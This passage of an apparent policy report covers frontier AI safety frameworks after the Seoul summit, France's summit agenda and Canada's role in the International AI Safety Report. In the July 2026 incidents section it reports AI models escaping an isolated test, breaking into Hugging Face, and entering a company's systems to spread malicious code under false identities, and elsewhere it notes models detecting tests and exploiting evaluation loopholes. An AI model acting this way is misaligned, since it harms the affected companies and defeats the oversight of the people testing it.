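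The companies that missed the deadline made little visible progress afterwards. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed the same 12 companies as having published frontier frameworks. Six signatories had published nothing that qualified: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counted neither as a frontier framework.

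Some of these companies could argue that they had nothing to report, since the commitments apply only to frontier models. That defence is reasonable for a company that has stopped competing to build them, but less convincing from one that pledged to publish a document by a fixed date. Cohere and Naver were not at the frontier either, and both produced one.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine large developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Z.ai and Mistral still had no published framework. The institute's earlier table, *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), had listed Z.ai's framework as published, but METR's list contradicted this and the institute has since changed the entry. The number of companies with published frameworks is therefore probably still close to 12 of 20 in late 2026, nearly two years after the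 deadline.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. Neither had DeepSeek or Alibaba, which did not sign, so signing made no visible difference among Chinese companies. These companies may still take precautions. China regulates AI through national laws, local rules and technical standards, and its companies are less in the habit of publishing their own policies. Z.ai's chief executive has personally signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be developed safely, which no American chief executive in the index has done. But Z.ai, the only Chinese company to sign at the summit itself, has not published the framework it promised there.

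### How good the frameworks are

A company can publish a framework that commits it to very little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues from the nonprofit SaferAI tested all 12 frameworks for this in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They scored each one from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria based on established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

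The benchmark behind those marks is deliberately aspirational, and companies have had only a few years to work out what took aviation decades. The researchers also scored what companies wrote down, so a careful company with a short document could score lower than a careless one with a long document. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. But the low marks are not just the result of an impossible test, because a company that copied the best provision its peers had adopted on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

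Several of the weaknesses bear directly on the Seoul text. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The closing note in Seoul had asked that outsiders be able to judge whether a company has crossed a threshold, and they cannot do that with such terms. Companies also reserved a lot of discretion. Most used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development, and several measured risk relative to their competitors, which would let standards fall across the industry at once. Seven of the 12 frameworks did not mention internal audit.

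METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) allows a more direct comparison with the promise to stop. Of the 12 frameworks, nine contained capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only six had all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The Seoul text allowed companies to define thresholds by something other than capability, so a framework without capability thresholds is not automatically a breach. Still, fewer than a third of the 20 signatories had written down conditions for both kinds of halt.

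The middle powers did not do especially well with their own companies. Cohere and Naver had the two lowest scores in the SaferAI study, at 8% and 10%. Samsung's document did not count, and Mistral missed a deadline set for the summit in Paris, where it is based. Cohere said it left the risk of AI systems acting or replicating by themselves out of its framework because it considered the research on those risks immature. A government has a weaker case for asking Google to take a risk seriously when its own leading AI company says publicly that the evidence is too thin.

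### Promises that companies weakened

xAI offers the clearest case of a company moving its own line. Its draft framework specified capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, a model whose results on cyber tests exceeded them, and in August it published a final framework without those thresholds. Stelling and colleagues also note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally reports a model's test results, although its framework had committed it to sharing them. A year later the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute could find no procedure at xAI that connected crossing a threshold to a decision about deployment. Explicit procedures of that kind were one of the eight numbered commitments in Seoul.

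The more consequential retreat is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally as they approach their red lines, according to the institute's 2026 index. The index also reports that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. These companies had done the most to meet the Seoul standard, and one reviewer described their changes as a "moving goalpost". Anthropic made its change in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, and METR lists four further revisions since then.

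It is debatable whether this broke the promise. The Seoul text lets companies revise their approach if they explain why, and they can say they have done so. There is also a serious argument that if a careful developer stops while a careless one carries on, the world may be no safer, and the careful developer loses its influence over what happens next. But the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks could not be contained had no exception for competition. Competition was the most predictable reason for a company to want an exception, and a promise that lapses under competition gives little protection in the circumstances it was written for.

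Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. All three set the condition that well-resourced competitors in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. South Korea and Britain had obtained a promise that each company could keep on its own, but the companies' new offer depends on an agreement between Washington and Beijing, which no middle power can deliver.

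Companies have done better at keeping the less demanding promises. Anthropic and Meta told the institute in 2026 that they had substantially implemented their frameworks, while the institute classed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. These classifications rest largely on the companies' own reports. On sharing information with governments, OpenAI said in its survey response that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body.

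### Would they have done it anyway?

Three of the 12 frameworks owe little or nothing to the summit. Anthropic published its first one in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024, the month of the summit, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). *From Turing to Tomorrow* describes the Seoul commitments as drawing inspiration from these companies' existing frameworks. DeepMind's timing leaves some room for doubt, since it may have published its framework because it expected to be asked for one at the summit.

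The list of existing practices wasn't new either. In July 2023 the White House had obtained voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) later used those commitments to test its own proposals. The eight practices that companies affirmed in Seoul match the White House list item by item. The Seoul commitments added the framework, the thresholds, the promise to stop and the deadline.

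Magic published its policy in July 2024, seven months before it signed any commitments. This suggests that frameworks were spreading between companies without government help.

That leaves eight companies that published only after the summit:

| First framework | Companies, with SaferAI's score |
|---|---|
| Before the summit, or in the same month | Anthropic (34%), OpenAI (33%), Google DeepMind (20%) |
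| After the summit but before signing | Magic (11%) |
| After the summit, by March 2025 | G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Microsoft (18%), Amazon (18%), xAI (16%), Nvidia (16%), Naver (10%), Cohere (8%) |
| None by December 2025 | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

The timing suggests that the deadline mattered. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* counted four frameworks in September 2024, and METR counted 12 in March 2025. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are the most useful cases because they had made the White House commitments in 2023 but published no framework for more than a year. In Seoul they promised a specific document by a specific date, and they produced it. Pressure from their own government is an unlikely explanation, since Donald Trump had returned to office in January 2025 and revoked his predecessor's main executive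 order on AI on his first day.

Other causes surely contributed. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models were due to begin in August 2025, so companies had reason to prepare. The leading laboratories had also made frameworks seem expected of serious developers. Either pressure might eventually have produced most of these documents, but neither explains why companies published them around a summit in February.

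The later frameworks had a median score of 17%, compared with 34%, 33% and 20% for the three companies that had started earlier. We would expect this pattern if the later companies acted more out of concern for their standing than because they had been persuaded.

Signing also had no effect on Inflection, Mistral or the three Chinese companies. At most, the record supports the claim that the Seoul summit sped up, and perhaps caused, the publication of up to eight frameworks, five of them by large American companies (Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI). The case is weakest for Nvidia because it joined only days before the deadline. These publications are still a real result for two governments with no power over any of the five companies.

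### What the law took over

California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, has since required every large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what would count as a violation. In Europe, companies that sign the AI Act's code of practice must give a framework to the EU's AI Office. Mistral has signed the code, so it may have to give the office a framework, though it never published one.

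The law now provides much of the pressure to publish safety frameworks that the Seoul promise did. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European compliance dates approached. A large American developer considering withdrawing its framework today would have to worry about California law before its promise in Seoul.

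Legislators now require developers to publish safety frameworks, which was the easier part of the Seoul commitments, but the harder promise, to stop, is still voluntary. California's law requires a developer to describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk and to follow what it writes, but the developer largely decides what to write. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework that refers to the Californian and European rules. Two months later, it loosened the pause commitments in its voluntary policy.

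The Seoul summit may still deserve some credit for California's law. By 2025 most of the large American developers already published the document that legislators wanted to require, which made the requirement easier to introduce than a new obligation. In a statement accompanying the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, wrote that the commitments helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation. But it is hard to measure how much credit the summit deserves, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks could have served California as models without it.

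### The Security Council and APEC

South Korea made its next two attempts in bodies that include both the United States and China. By then it had a new president, Lee Jae-myung, and its parliament had passed an AI Basic Act to regulate the technology at home.

South Korea held the rotating presidency of the United Nations Security Council in September 2025, and Lee used it to chair a high-level debate on AI and international peace and security on 24 September. The debate put the subject in front of all five permanent members, but this kind of debate needs no agreed text and the Council adopted none, so neither great power endorsed anything. Both restated positions they already held. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, rejected centralised international control of AI, while China supported a leading role for the United Nations.

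Five weeks later South Korea hosted the leaders of APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies that works by consensus and makes no binding rules. On 1 November, in Gyeongju, they adopted an APEC AI Initiative for 2026 to 2030. This time both great powers agreed to the text. Trump had already left the country, so his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, represented the United States. Xi Jinping attended and promoted China's plan for a World AI Cooperation Organization.

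Getting that agreement meant leaving out the safety issues discussed in 2024. In Seoul, ministers wrote about biological weapons and models that escape human control, but China did not sign. The initiative that both powers accepted in Gyeongju is mainly about innovation and growth, helping people and businesses acquire the skills to use AI, and investment in infrastructure. It contains no danger thresholds, no tests before release and no promise by any developer to stop, and it does not require either power or its companies to take any precautions with frontier models.

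## Why did France move the 2025 summit away from safety, and why did it return to the subject in 2026?

South Korea left frontier safety out of the 2025 APEC initiative to get a text that both great powers would accept. France had already cut most of the subject from the agenda of a summit that February, and it controlled that agenda. President Macron's government wanted to attract investors and help Mistral grow, and Macron had argued in 2023 against strict European rules for AI developers. France returned to the subject of severe risks after July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into a Franco-American company.

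Researchers who use the norm life cycle mostly count how many states have adopted a norm. That count would mislead them here, because 58 countries endorsed the Paris statement and only 27 endorsed the ministers' text in Seoul, even though the Paris statement contained almost nothing about dangerous models.

### What went out and what came in

At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU acknowledged AI's "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" (quoted by the Chartered Institute of Export & International Trade). *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) assigned developers of frontier AI "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety. Ministers in Seoul later named particular capabilities. The AI Action Summit (2025) included very little of this in its Paris statement.

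| Subject | Bletchley and Seoul | Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | "Serious, even catastrophic" | No mention |
| Dangerous capabilities | Helping people make chemical or biological weapons; evading human oversight | No mention |
| Frontier developers | A special responsibility for safety, including testing | Signatories "note" the earlier voluntary commitments |
| Danger thresholds | Governments plan proposals in time for Paris | No mention |

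The Paris signatories covered safety in one three-sentence paragraph. They praised the two earlier summits, noted the companies' promises and said they would keep working on transparency and on AI's risks to information integrity. Elsewhere in their statement, "safe" appears only in lists of adjectives, between "ethical" and "secure".

The 2025 summit statement focused on other subjects. The first of its six priorities was access to AI for countries that lack it. A new platform and incubator for "public interest AI" would give countries help with data, computing power and training, and support digital tools that anyone can use. The signatories welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use, and supported a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. Some of this built on the wider agenda in Seoul.

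Companies then published safety frameworks, while governments left their threshold proposals unfinished. France shared responsibility for those proposals because its minister signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The Paris statement doesn't mention the proposals or assign them to a later meeting. The follow-up events it lists are a summit in Kigali, a forum on AI ethics in Thailand, China's World AI Conference and the AI for Good summit in Geneva.

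France and India also ran a working group on governance before the summit. Its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, write in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that it brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups for seven months. They warned that competition could become a "race to the bottom" in which developers neglected safety. But Meyer notes in *The Paris AI Summit* that they also had to call the group's discussions on making national standards and policies compatible "inconclusive".

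American pressure doesn't explain the change of subject, because the word "safety" had gone from the summit's title almost six months before Donald Trump's re-election. In May 2024 the leaders in Seoul were already looking forward to an "AI Action Summit", according to the text published by the Australian Government. The prospect of Trump's return may have affected the details. Meyer thinks the working group seemed to anticipate the new administration when it stressed that governance did not always mean regulation.

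### Mistral and the case against regulating models

Macron's enthusiasm for the AI industry was well known before the Bletchley summit. In June 2023, *France President Emmanuel Macron isn’t worried about A.I. destroying humanity* (Vanham and Gordon, 2023) reported that he wanted to "invest like crazy" in AI while American AI leaders were warning that it might destroy humanity.

In November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding EU rules for foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build applications. The three governments wanted the law to cover applications and their uses. For example, it would cover ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model behind it (Fortune, 2023). Developers would follow a code of conduct based on the Hiroshima principles, publish technical data sheets and have some leeway on sanctions, according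 to Agence Europe. France was therefore using Japan's voluntary code as a reason not to legislate on foundation models.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the three governments' resistance to pressure from their own AI companies. Fortune reported that Cédric O, a co-founder of Mistral and a close ally of Macron, was leading the company's lobbying.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, also argued that governments should regulate what people do with a foundation model rather than the model itself (quoted in Willison, 2023). He compared a model to an engine, or to the programming language C. People write malware in C, but governments ban the malware without banning C.

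The comparison works for a model that can do little harm without further engineering, but badly for the capabilities that ministers described in Seoul. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only the model, so a regulator who waits until it is used will act too late. The argument was easier to defend when Mensch made it in 2023, because models were much weaker then.

Macron made the economic case in Toulouse that December, after EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act. He said Europe was going to "regulate something we're no longer producing or inventing", in the translation Futu published. Brussels Signal's *EU’s AI regulation framework ‘not a good idea’, Macron says* (2023) adds that he thought the law could damage European competitiveness.

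The Paris agenda follows from these positions, because if the danger lies in how people use AI, a summit should discuss jobs, energy and access. The statement also favours open AI models and warns against market concentration. Both points suit Mistral, which releases many of its models for anyone to download and competes with much larger American companies. Mistral's influence on the text is only an inference from this fit, and poorer countries had their own reasons to want open models. France also used the summit to promote investment pledges, which would have been harder at a meeting about catastrophe.

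### Whether the wider agenda brought in more states

France's defence is that most governments had little reason to care about a discussion of frontier models among countries that build them or hope to. The Paris statement reports participants from more than 100 countries and stresses the urgency of narrowing inequalities. UN secretary-general António Guterres supported this view at the summit, warning against a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots", according to the UN text of his speech.

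Much of the increase from 27 countries to 58 reflects a change in who signed for Europe. In Seoul, five EU members signed alongside the EU itself. In Paris all 27 did, which accounts for 22 of the 37 additions. The other 15 were Armenia, Brazil, Cambodia, China, Djibouti, Kazakhstan, Monaco, Morocco, Norway, Senegal, Serbia, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay and the Vatican. African participation did grow, from three countries to seven, and the African Union Commission signed too. China's signature mattered most, though China had already signed the much more alarming text at Bletchley.

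Six countries that had signed in Seoul did not sign in Paris: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States refused more because the new administration was hostile to regulation than because of anything in the French agenda. Britain's refusal is more awkward for the organisers because a British spokesman, quoted by Meyer, complained that the text lacked practical clarity on governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Meyer suspects that Britain mainly wanted to stay close to Washington. That may well be right, but the complaint about the text was accurate.

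The 58 signatories endorsed inclusive and sustainable AI in general terms, so their signatures could not have tipped a norm about testing frontier models, even though their number was close to the third of UN members at which Finnemore and Sikkink saw norms begin to tip.

The critics' main charge is that Paris wasted time. Governments meeting in Seoul had also agreed to work together on guidelines for safety testing, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. In November 2026 Macron asked governments and developers to set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models, two and a half years after France agreed to much the same work.

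In *What AI Summits Are For*, Leicht is equally harsh about Paris, calling it "a competition in naive boosterism", but for different reasons. He also thinks Bletchley was slightly premature, and he expects the United States and China to govern frontier AI without regard to anyone else.

If the Paris summit in February 2025 had focused on safety, the United States would probably still not have signed, so France's change of subject did not prevent a global agreement. France could still have published the threshold proposals with Britain, South Korea, Canada and the other governments that had promised them. That would have given companies and legislators a draft to work from while the companies were setting their own thresholds.

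### Children, access and standards at Évian

France's next major forum after the Paris summit was the G7, which it chaired in 2026. It kept broad digital governance off the leaders' agenda for Trump's sake and concentrated on protecting children. CP24 (2026) reported that digital ministers prepared for this in May by agreeing on common principles, which include age verification, protection for minors from the design stage and action against illegal content. The United States objected to discussing AI's environmental impact, which had been a subject in Paris, and ministers agreed to mention only AI's energy consumption.

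At Évian in June, the G7 leaders asked companies to make conversational AI safer for minors through protective default settings, parental controls and age checks. They called the ban on child sexual abuse material a "non-negotiable principle" in the development of AI, and told ministers to assess progress by the end of the year. The guest countries (Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea) supported the call. Chatham House describes the action the leaders asked companies to take as essentially voluntary.

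The leaders' declaration on children says that research "benefits from" shared data, impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models, with the stated purpose of evaluating the effect on minors' safety. Bitter quotes this passage and credits the leaders with a unanimous agreement on all three, but it isn't an agreement to evaluate frontier models for severe risks.

Incident sharing and AI infrastructure were prominent in the talks, according to Tanner and colleagues, but the G7 leaders committed to little in writing. They asked cyber experts to share information "as appropriate" and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk to one another, but did not say what counts as an incident, who should report it or how quickly. On supply chains, they announced a non-binding alliance for critical minerals.

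The guest list attracted more attention than the texts. Heads of AI companies joined the leaders for a working lunch on the last day. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, counts it as the second formal session with company representatives at a G7 summit, after France hosted internet executives at Deauville in 2011. Besides the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, France invited companies from every G7 member, including Mistral, Cohere, Sakana AI of Japan, Black Forest Labs of Germany, Domyn of Italy and Synthesia of Britain. Bitter reads the list as a sign that the other members wanted to depend less on the United States.

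The American companies arrived with proposals:

- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a standards body led by the United States, working closely with other democracies, according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026).
- Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an international forum that would set accepted standards for testing and provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks.
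- Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed cooperation on cyber operations, bioterrorism and intelligence. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* adds that he also wanted structured access to frontier models, and trade in chips that excluded China.

These proposals went further on severe risks than the declarations the leaders adopted, but they also served the companies' interests. Brookings points out that a single standard would spare developers from following different rules in each country. It recommends accepting the offer only if governments and civil society take part and the result is enforceable. OpenAI's Chris Lehane told reporters that common standards could also help other countries keep their access to frontier models, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026).

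Macron's concern was access, because the US order that took Anthropic's two newest models offline had barred foreign nationals from using them. Newsday (2026) reported that he called it a "good thing" that Washington recognised the danger of such models but criticised the response as "strictly nationalist". He urged the United States not to keep the best AI to itself, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) describes talks on letting "trusted partners" use the most advanced American models. *Dependance Day* (2026), by the French government's advisory council on AI, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, similarly treats the cut-off as a reason for greater European autonomy.

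Macron did ask for stronger international regulation at the end of the summit, according to Newswav's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards*. This was very different from his speech in Toulouse. But in June 2026, the danger France felt most directly was losing access to American models.

### The incidents of July 2026

Less than a month later, between 9 and 13 July, OpenAI models that were supposed to be isolated from the internet escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes tens of thousands of automated actions. The company needed its own AI agents to reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events. Versions of Anthropic's Claude also entered a company's systems without permission and tried to distribute malicious code under false identities.

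Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, wrote in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026) that France asked the UN Security Council to meet on 23 September because of the incidents. He emphasised that they happened after both companies had promised to make their models more secure, and added that it would be naive to assume that governments had heard about every incident. The OpenAI models acted outside the limits their developer had set. Barrot says they were trying to steal the answers to their test, but METR, which investigated, thought they were mainly trying to learn how it was scored.

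These events were hard for Paris to ignore, partly because Hugging Face has French founders. Barrot called the company Franco-American. France also held the Council's presidency that month, so it could act quickly. South Korea had used its presidency a year earlier for a general debate on AI, but Barrot summoned the heads of the companies concerned. Altman attended in person, while Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face took part remotely.

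The incidents also undercut the position that France had taken in 2023. Mensch had argued for regulating how models are used rather than the models themselves. The OpenAI models did their damage during a test, before any customer had used them, so a law that covered only applications would not have applied. If the French government had accepted the engine analogy in good faith, it now had a strong reason to reconsider it.

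By November Macron was speaking of "real risks to our collective security" and supporting independent public assessments of the most advanced models, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the declaration from his meeting that month, lists the Hiroshima Process, the Seoul commitments, the Évian meeting and the Security Council session as earlier efforts that prepared the way, but omits the 2025 Paris summit.

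### A promoter of one norm, or a convener?

This sequence suggests that France changes the subject it promotes as its interests change. It resisted rules on models when Mistral was new, promoted AI's opportunities when it wanted investment, and asked for access when Washington cut it off. It made severe risks the main subject only after an attack on a company with French roots. Even then, industry remained a priority. Less than four weeks after the Paris Call, Macron was pressing Europe to invest faster to keep up with the United States and China, as Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026) reported.

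On a more generous reading, France changed its mind because the evidence changed, as a government should, and the evidence in July was new and serious. France can also want a domestic industry and want that industry to be safe. Some of its positions have been steady. It pursued child protection from the ministers' meeting in May to November, when Macron wanted AI banned wherever it threatened children, according to Euronews' *Macron wants AI banned wherever it threatens children* (2026). It has also consistently included company heads in discussions with governments.

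The best evidence would come from a case where safety conflicts with a French company's interests. Mistral signed the Paris Call (Stanciuc 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*), but as of June it had not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. If Macron's government pressed Mistral to publish one, or supported the EU's AI Office in enforcing the AI Act against it, that would be strong evidence against the convener theory. The theory would be close to proved if French officials sought exemptions for Mistral while demanding assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic.

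French behaviour at meetings that others host, such as the American G7 and the Swiss AI summit in 2027, would also help settle the question. A government committed to the norm would keep pressing for common evaluations at both, even without a recent incident or the credit that comes with hosting. Official papers could show whether French diplomats were preparing to bring severe AI risks before the Security Council before July 2026. Barrot's account puts the incidents first, so for now the record fits a convener better than a committed government.

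## What has Canada achieved by backing shared scientific assessment?

While France changed the subject it promoted from one forum to the next, Canadians have worked steadily to help scientists from many countries agree on what advanced AI can do and what could go wrong. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs a newer scientific panel at the United Nations. Lawmakers in California have used the report, and Chinese lawmakers seem to have used it too. Canada's share of the credit is less clear, because the British government commissioned the report and Canadian leaders did little to promote its findings abroad until the autumn of 2026.

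### The Global Partnership and the safety institute

Canada first tried to organise shared expertise on AI well before the safety summits. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI, which Macron compared to the UN's climate science panel. In June 2020 the two countries launched the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence with 13 other founding members. The United States joined after resisting at first, but China never did. The partnership had expert centres in Montreal and Paris, and its working groups covered responsible AI, data governance, innovation and the future of work. It never produced regular assessments of dangerous capabilities, and in 2024 its members merged it with the OECD's work on AI.

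In April 2024 the Canadian government announced C$2.4 billion for AI, including C$50 million (about 2%) for a safety institute. The institute opened that November inside the federal industry department. Its budget covers five years, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*, so it averages C$10 million a year.

Ottawa has since put three times as much into Bengio's own research. When reporters asked in September 2026 whether Canada was leading on AI safety, AI minister Evan Solomon pointed to C$150 million for Bengio's efforts to build a safer AI (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*, 2026). Research like this could help everyone even if no other government accepts a new norm, but it gives Canada no say in how American or Chinese companies train their models.

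### What Britain and Canada each put into the report

Governments at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 asked for a shared evidence base on advanced AI. The British government then commissioned the International AI Safety Report and placed its secretariat in what is now the UK AI Security Institute, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, from the Office of the Chair. The British Crown owns the report's copyright.

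The second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists a joint secretariat of nine people from the British institute and five from Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. The British institute is a government body, so British taxpayers pay for most of the staff.

Canada has mostly contributed people. Besides Bengio and the Mila staff, several writers and advisers work at Mila or the University of Toronto. The government nominated Mona Nemer, Canada's chief science adviser, to the advisory panel. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim version, and *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first full edition, both list her. A British minister and an Indian minister wrote forewords to the 2026 edition, but no Canadian minister did.

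Accounts of the report are often imprecise about who deserves credit. Ali, in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, calls the 2025 edition a UK government report, but the UK government only commissioned it and does not control its content. Canadians can also mistake it for a national project because Bengio leads it. The Canadian government's best claim to credit is indirect. Public money supported neural network research in Montreal and Toronto when few other funders were interested, and this helped to make Bengio the kind of scientist another government would choose. Ottawa funded that work as research policy, though, and was not trying to promote a norm.

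### How a finding gets into the text

If a writer wants to include evidence that AI models can help untrained people develop biological weapons, they draft a passage from existing research, and outside specialists in the subject check it. The editors then combine the chapters into a single draft and send it for review to the advisory panel, whose members come from more than 30 countries and international organisations, as well as to senior researchers, companies and civil society groups. The writers, the chapter leads and Bengio decide which comments to accept.

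Government nominees give "technical feedback only", and Bengio has the final responsibility, so they can object to the passage but cannot remove it. At the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. That process is slow and encourages bargaining over words, but a government that has approved a sentence finds it awkward to deny it later. The AI report can be published within a year and include what its writers think the evidence supports, but any government can ignore it without contradicting itself. The report also makes no policy recommendations.

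Companies can comment during the review but have no veto. Eighteen commented on the 2026 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their comments let the writers correct errors about systems that outsiders rarely see, but developers also end up reviewing descriptions of their own safety practices. None of the leading Chinese developers took part. Chinese expertise came from the Chinese government's nominee, two senior advisers at Tsinghua University and a writer from the consultancy Concordia AI.

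### From the 2025 edition to the 2026 edition

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Published before | Paris summit | New Delhi summit |
| Scope | Frontier risks, and also bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects | Risks that arise at the frontier |
| China | Nominated an expert | Nominated an expert |
| United States | Commerce Department took part | Declined to back it |

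Bengio and colleagues narrowed the report's scope after consulting widely. They thought careful analysis would be most useful where uncertainty was greatest, and they wanted to leave broader questions to the UN panel. The change made the report more useful to a government worried about frontier models, but removed some subjects that governments without an AI industry care about most. The 2026 edition adds more specific scenarios and forecasts, which draw on research with the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

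The newer edition also has more evidence. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Testing had also become less reliable, because it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

An annual report on AI dates quickly. Bengio and colleagues found that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. The UN panel later estimated that the length of software tasks that agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, agents would handle tasks three to eight times as long by the next edition. The team has tried to keep up by publishing shorter updates. In October, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025)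 covered new capabilities in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, and in November Bengio and colleagues covered safeguards and risk management.

The loss of American support matters more than any change to the content. Bengio confirmed in February 2026 that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to support the final version. The US government gave no public reason, but it had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement that January, so it may have objected to international commitments in general rather than to anything in the text. The 2025 edition was largely complete before Donald Trump returned to office.

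China has nominated an expert for every version of the report, starting with Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences for the interim version in 2024. Nominating an expert requires little of a government, and the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. But of the two states whose conduct matters most for frontier AI, China and the United States, only China has stayed involved throughout.

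### Traces in California and China

The report's most concrete use has been in California. In a July 2026 discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, policy specialists said that the public incident-reporting provisions of the state's Senate Bill 53 draw on the report and on California's own study of frontier AI. Those provisions cover four categories of risk and apply to companies that a Canadian law could hardly reach. However, California's own study was the more obvious source for its legislators to use.

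Participants in the same discussion said that the report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk now appear in Chinese AI law and guide later work to track those risks. Shared categories are better evidence that China borrowed from the report than general language about safety, which Chinese officials could have found anywhere. But the remarks were anonymous, and the summary does not name the law or show that any Chinese company had to do anything new. Participants also disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously before seeing evidence of human-level AI.

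If both accounts are right, legislators in both of the leading AI countries have worked from the report, which is an unusual achievement. However, the American ones were state legislators in California. Rival national governments citing the same findings would be much stronger evidence of common ground, and the US federal government's withdrawal in 2026 is evidence against it.

The effect on international talks is more diffuse. Tanner and colleagues report that participants saw different forums converging on the same list of problems, including job losses, biological risks and threats to people's autonomy, and partly credited the report and the UN panel. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, the EU's representative stressed the need for a credible and independent scientific baseline. Agreeing on the problems makes negotiation easier, but it doesn't commit anyone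 to a solution.

There is much less evidence that the report has changed what companies do. It describes their safety frameworks, and companies seem to have influenced the report more than the reverse. The Canadian company Cohere, for example, had left autonomous AI systems out of its safety framework. It later reviewed a report that was led by Canada's most prominent AI scientist and had a whole section on loss of control. If Cohere had revised its framework as a result, Canada would have a good example of scientific persuasion to show other governments.

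### The United Nations panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a stronger claim to represent the world than the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a summit to which Britain invited 28 countries. The panel reports to the Global Dialogue, in which all 193 UN member states can take part. Its 40 members come from all five UN regions and were chosen after a search across 140 countries. Bengio chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

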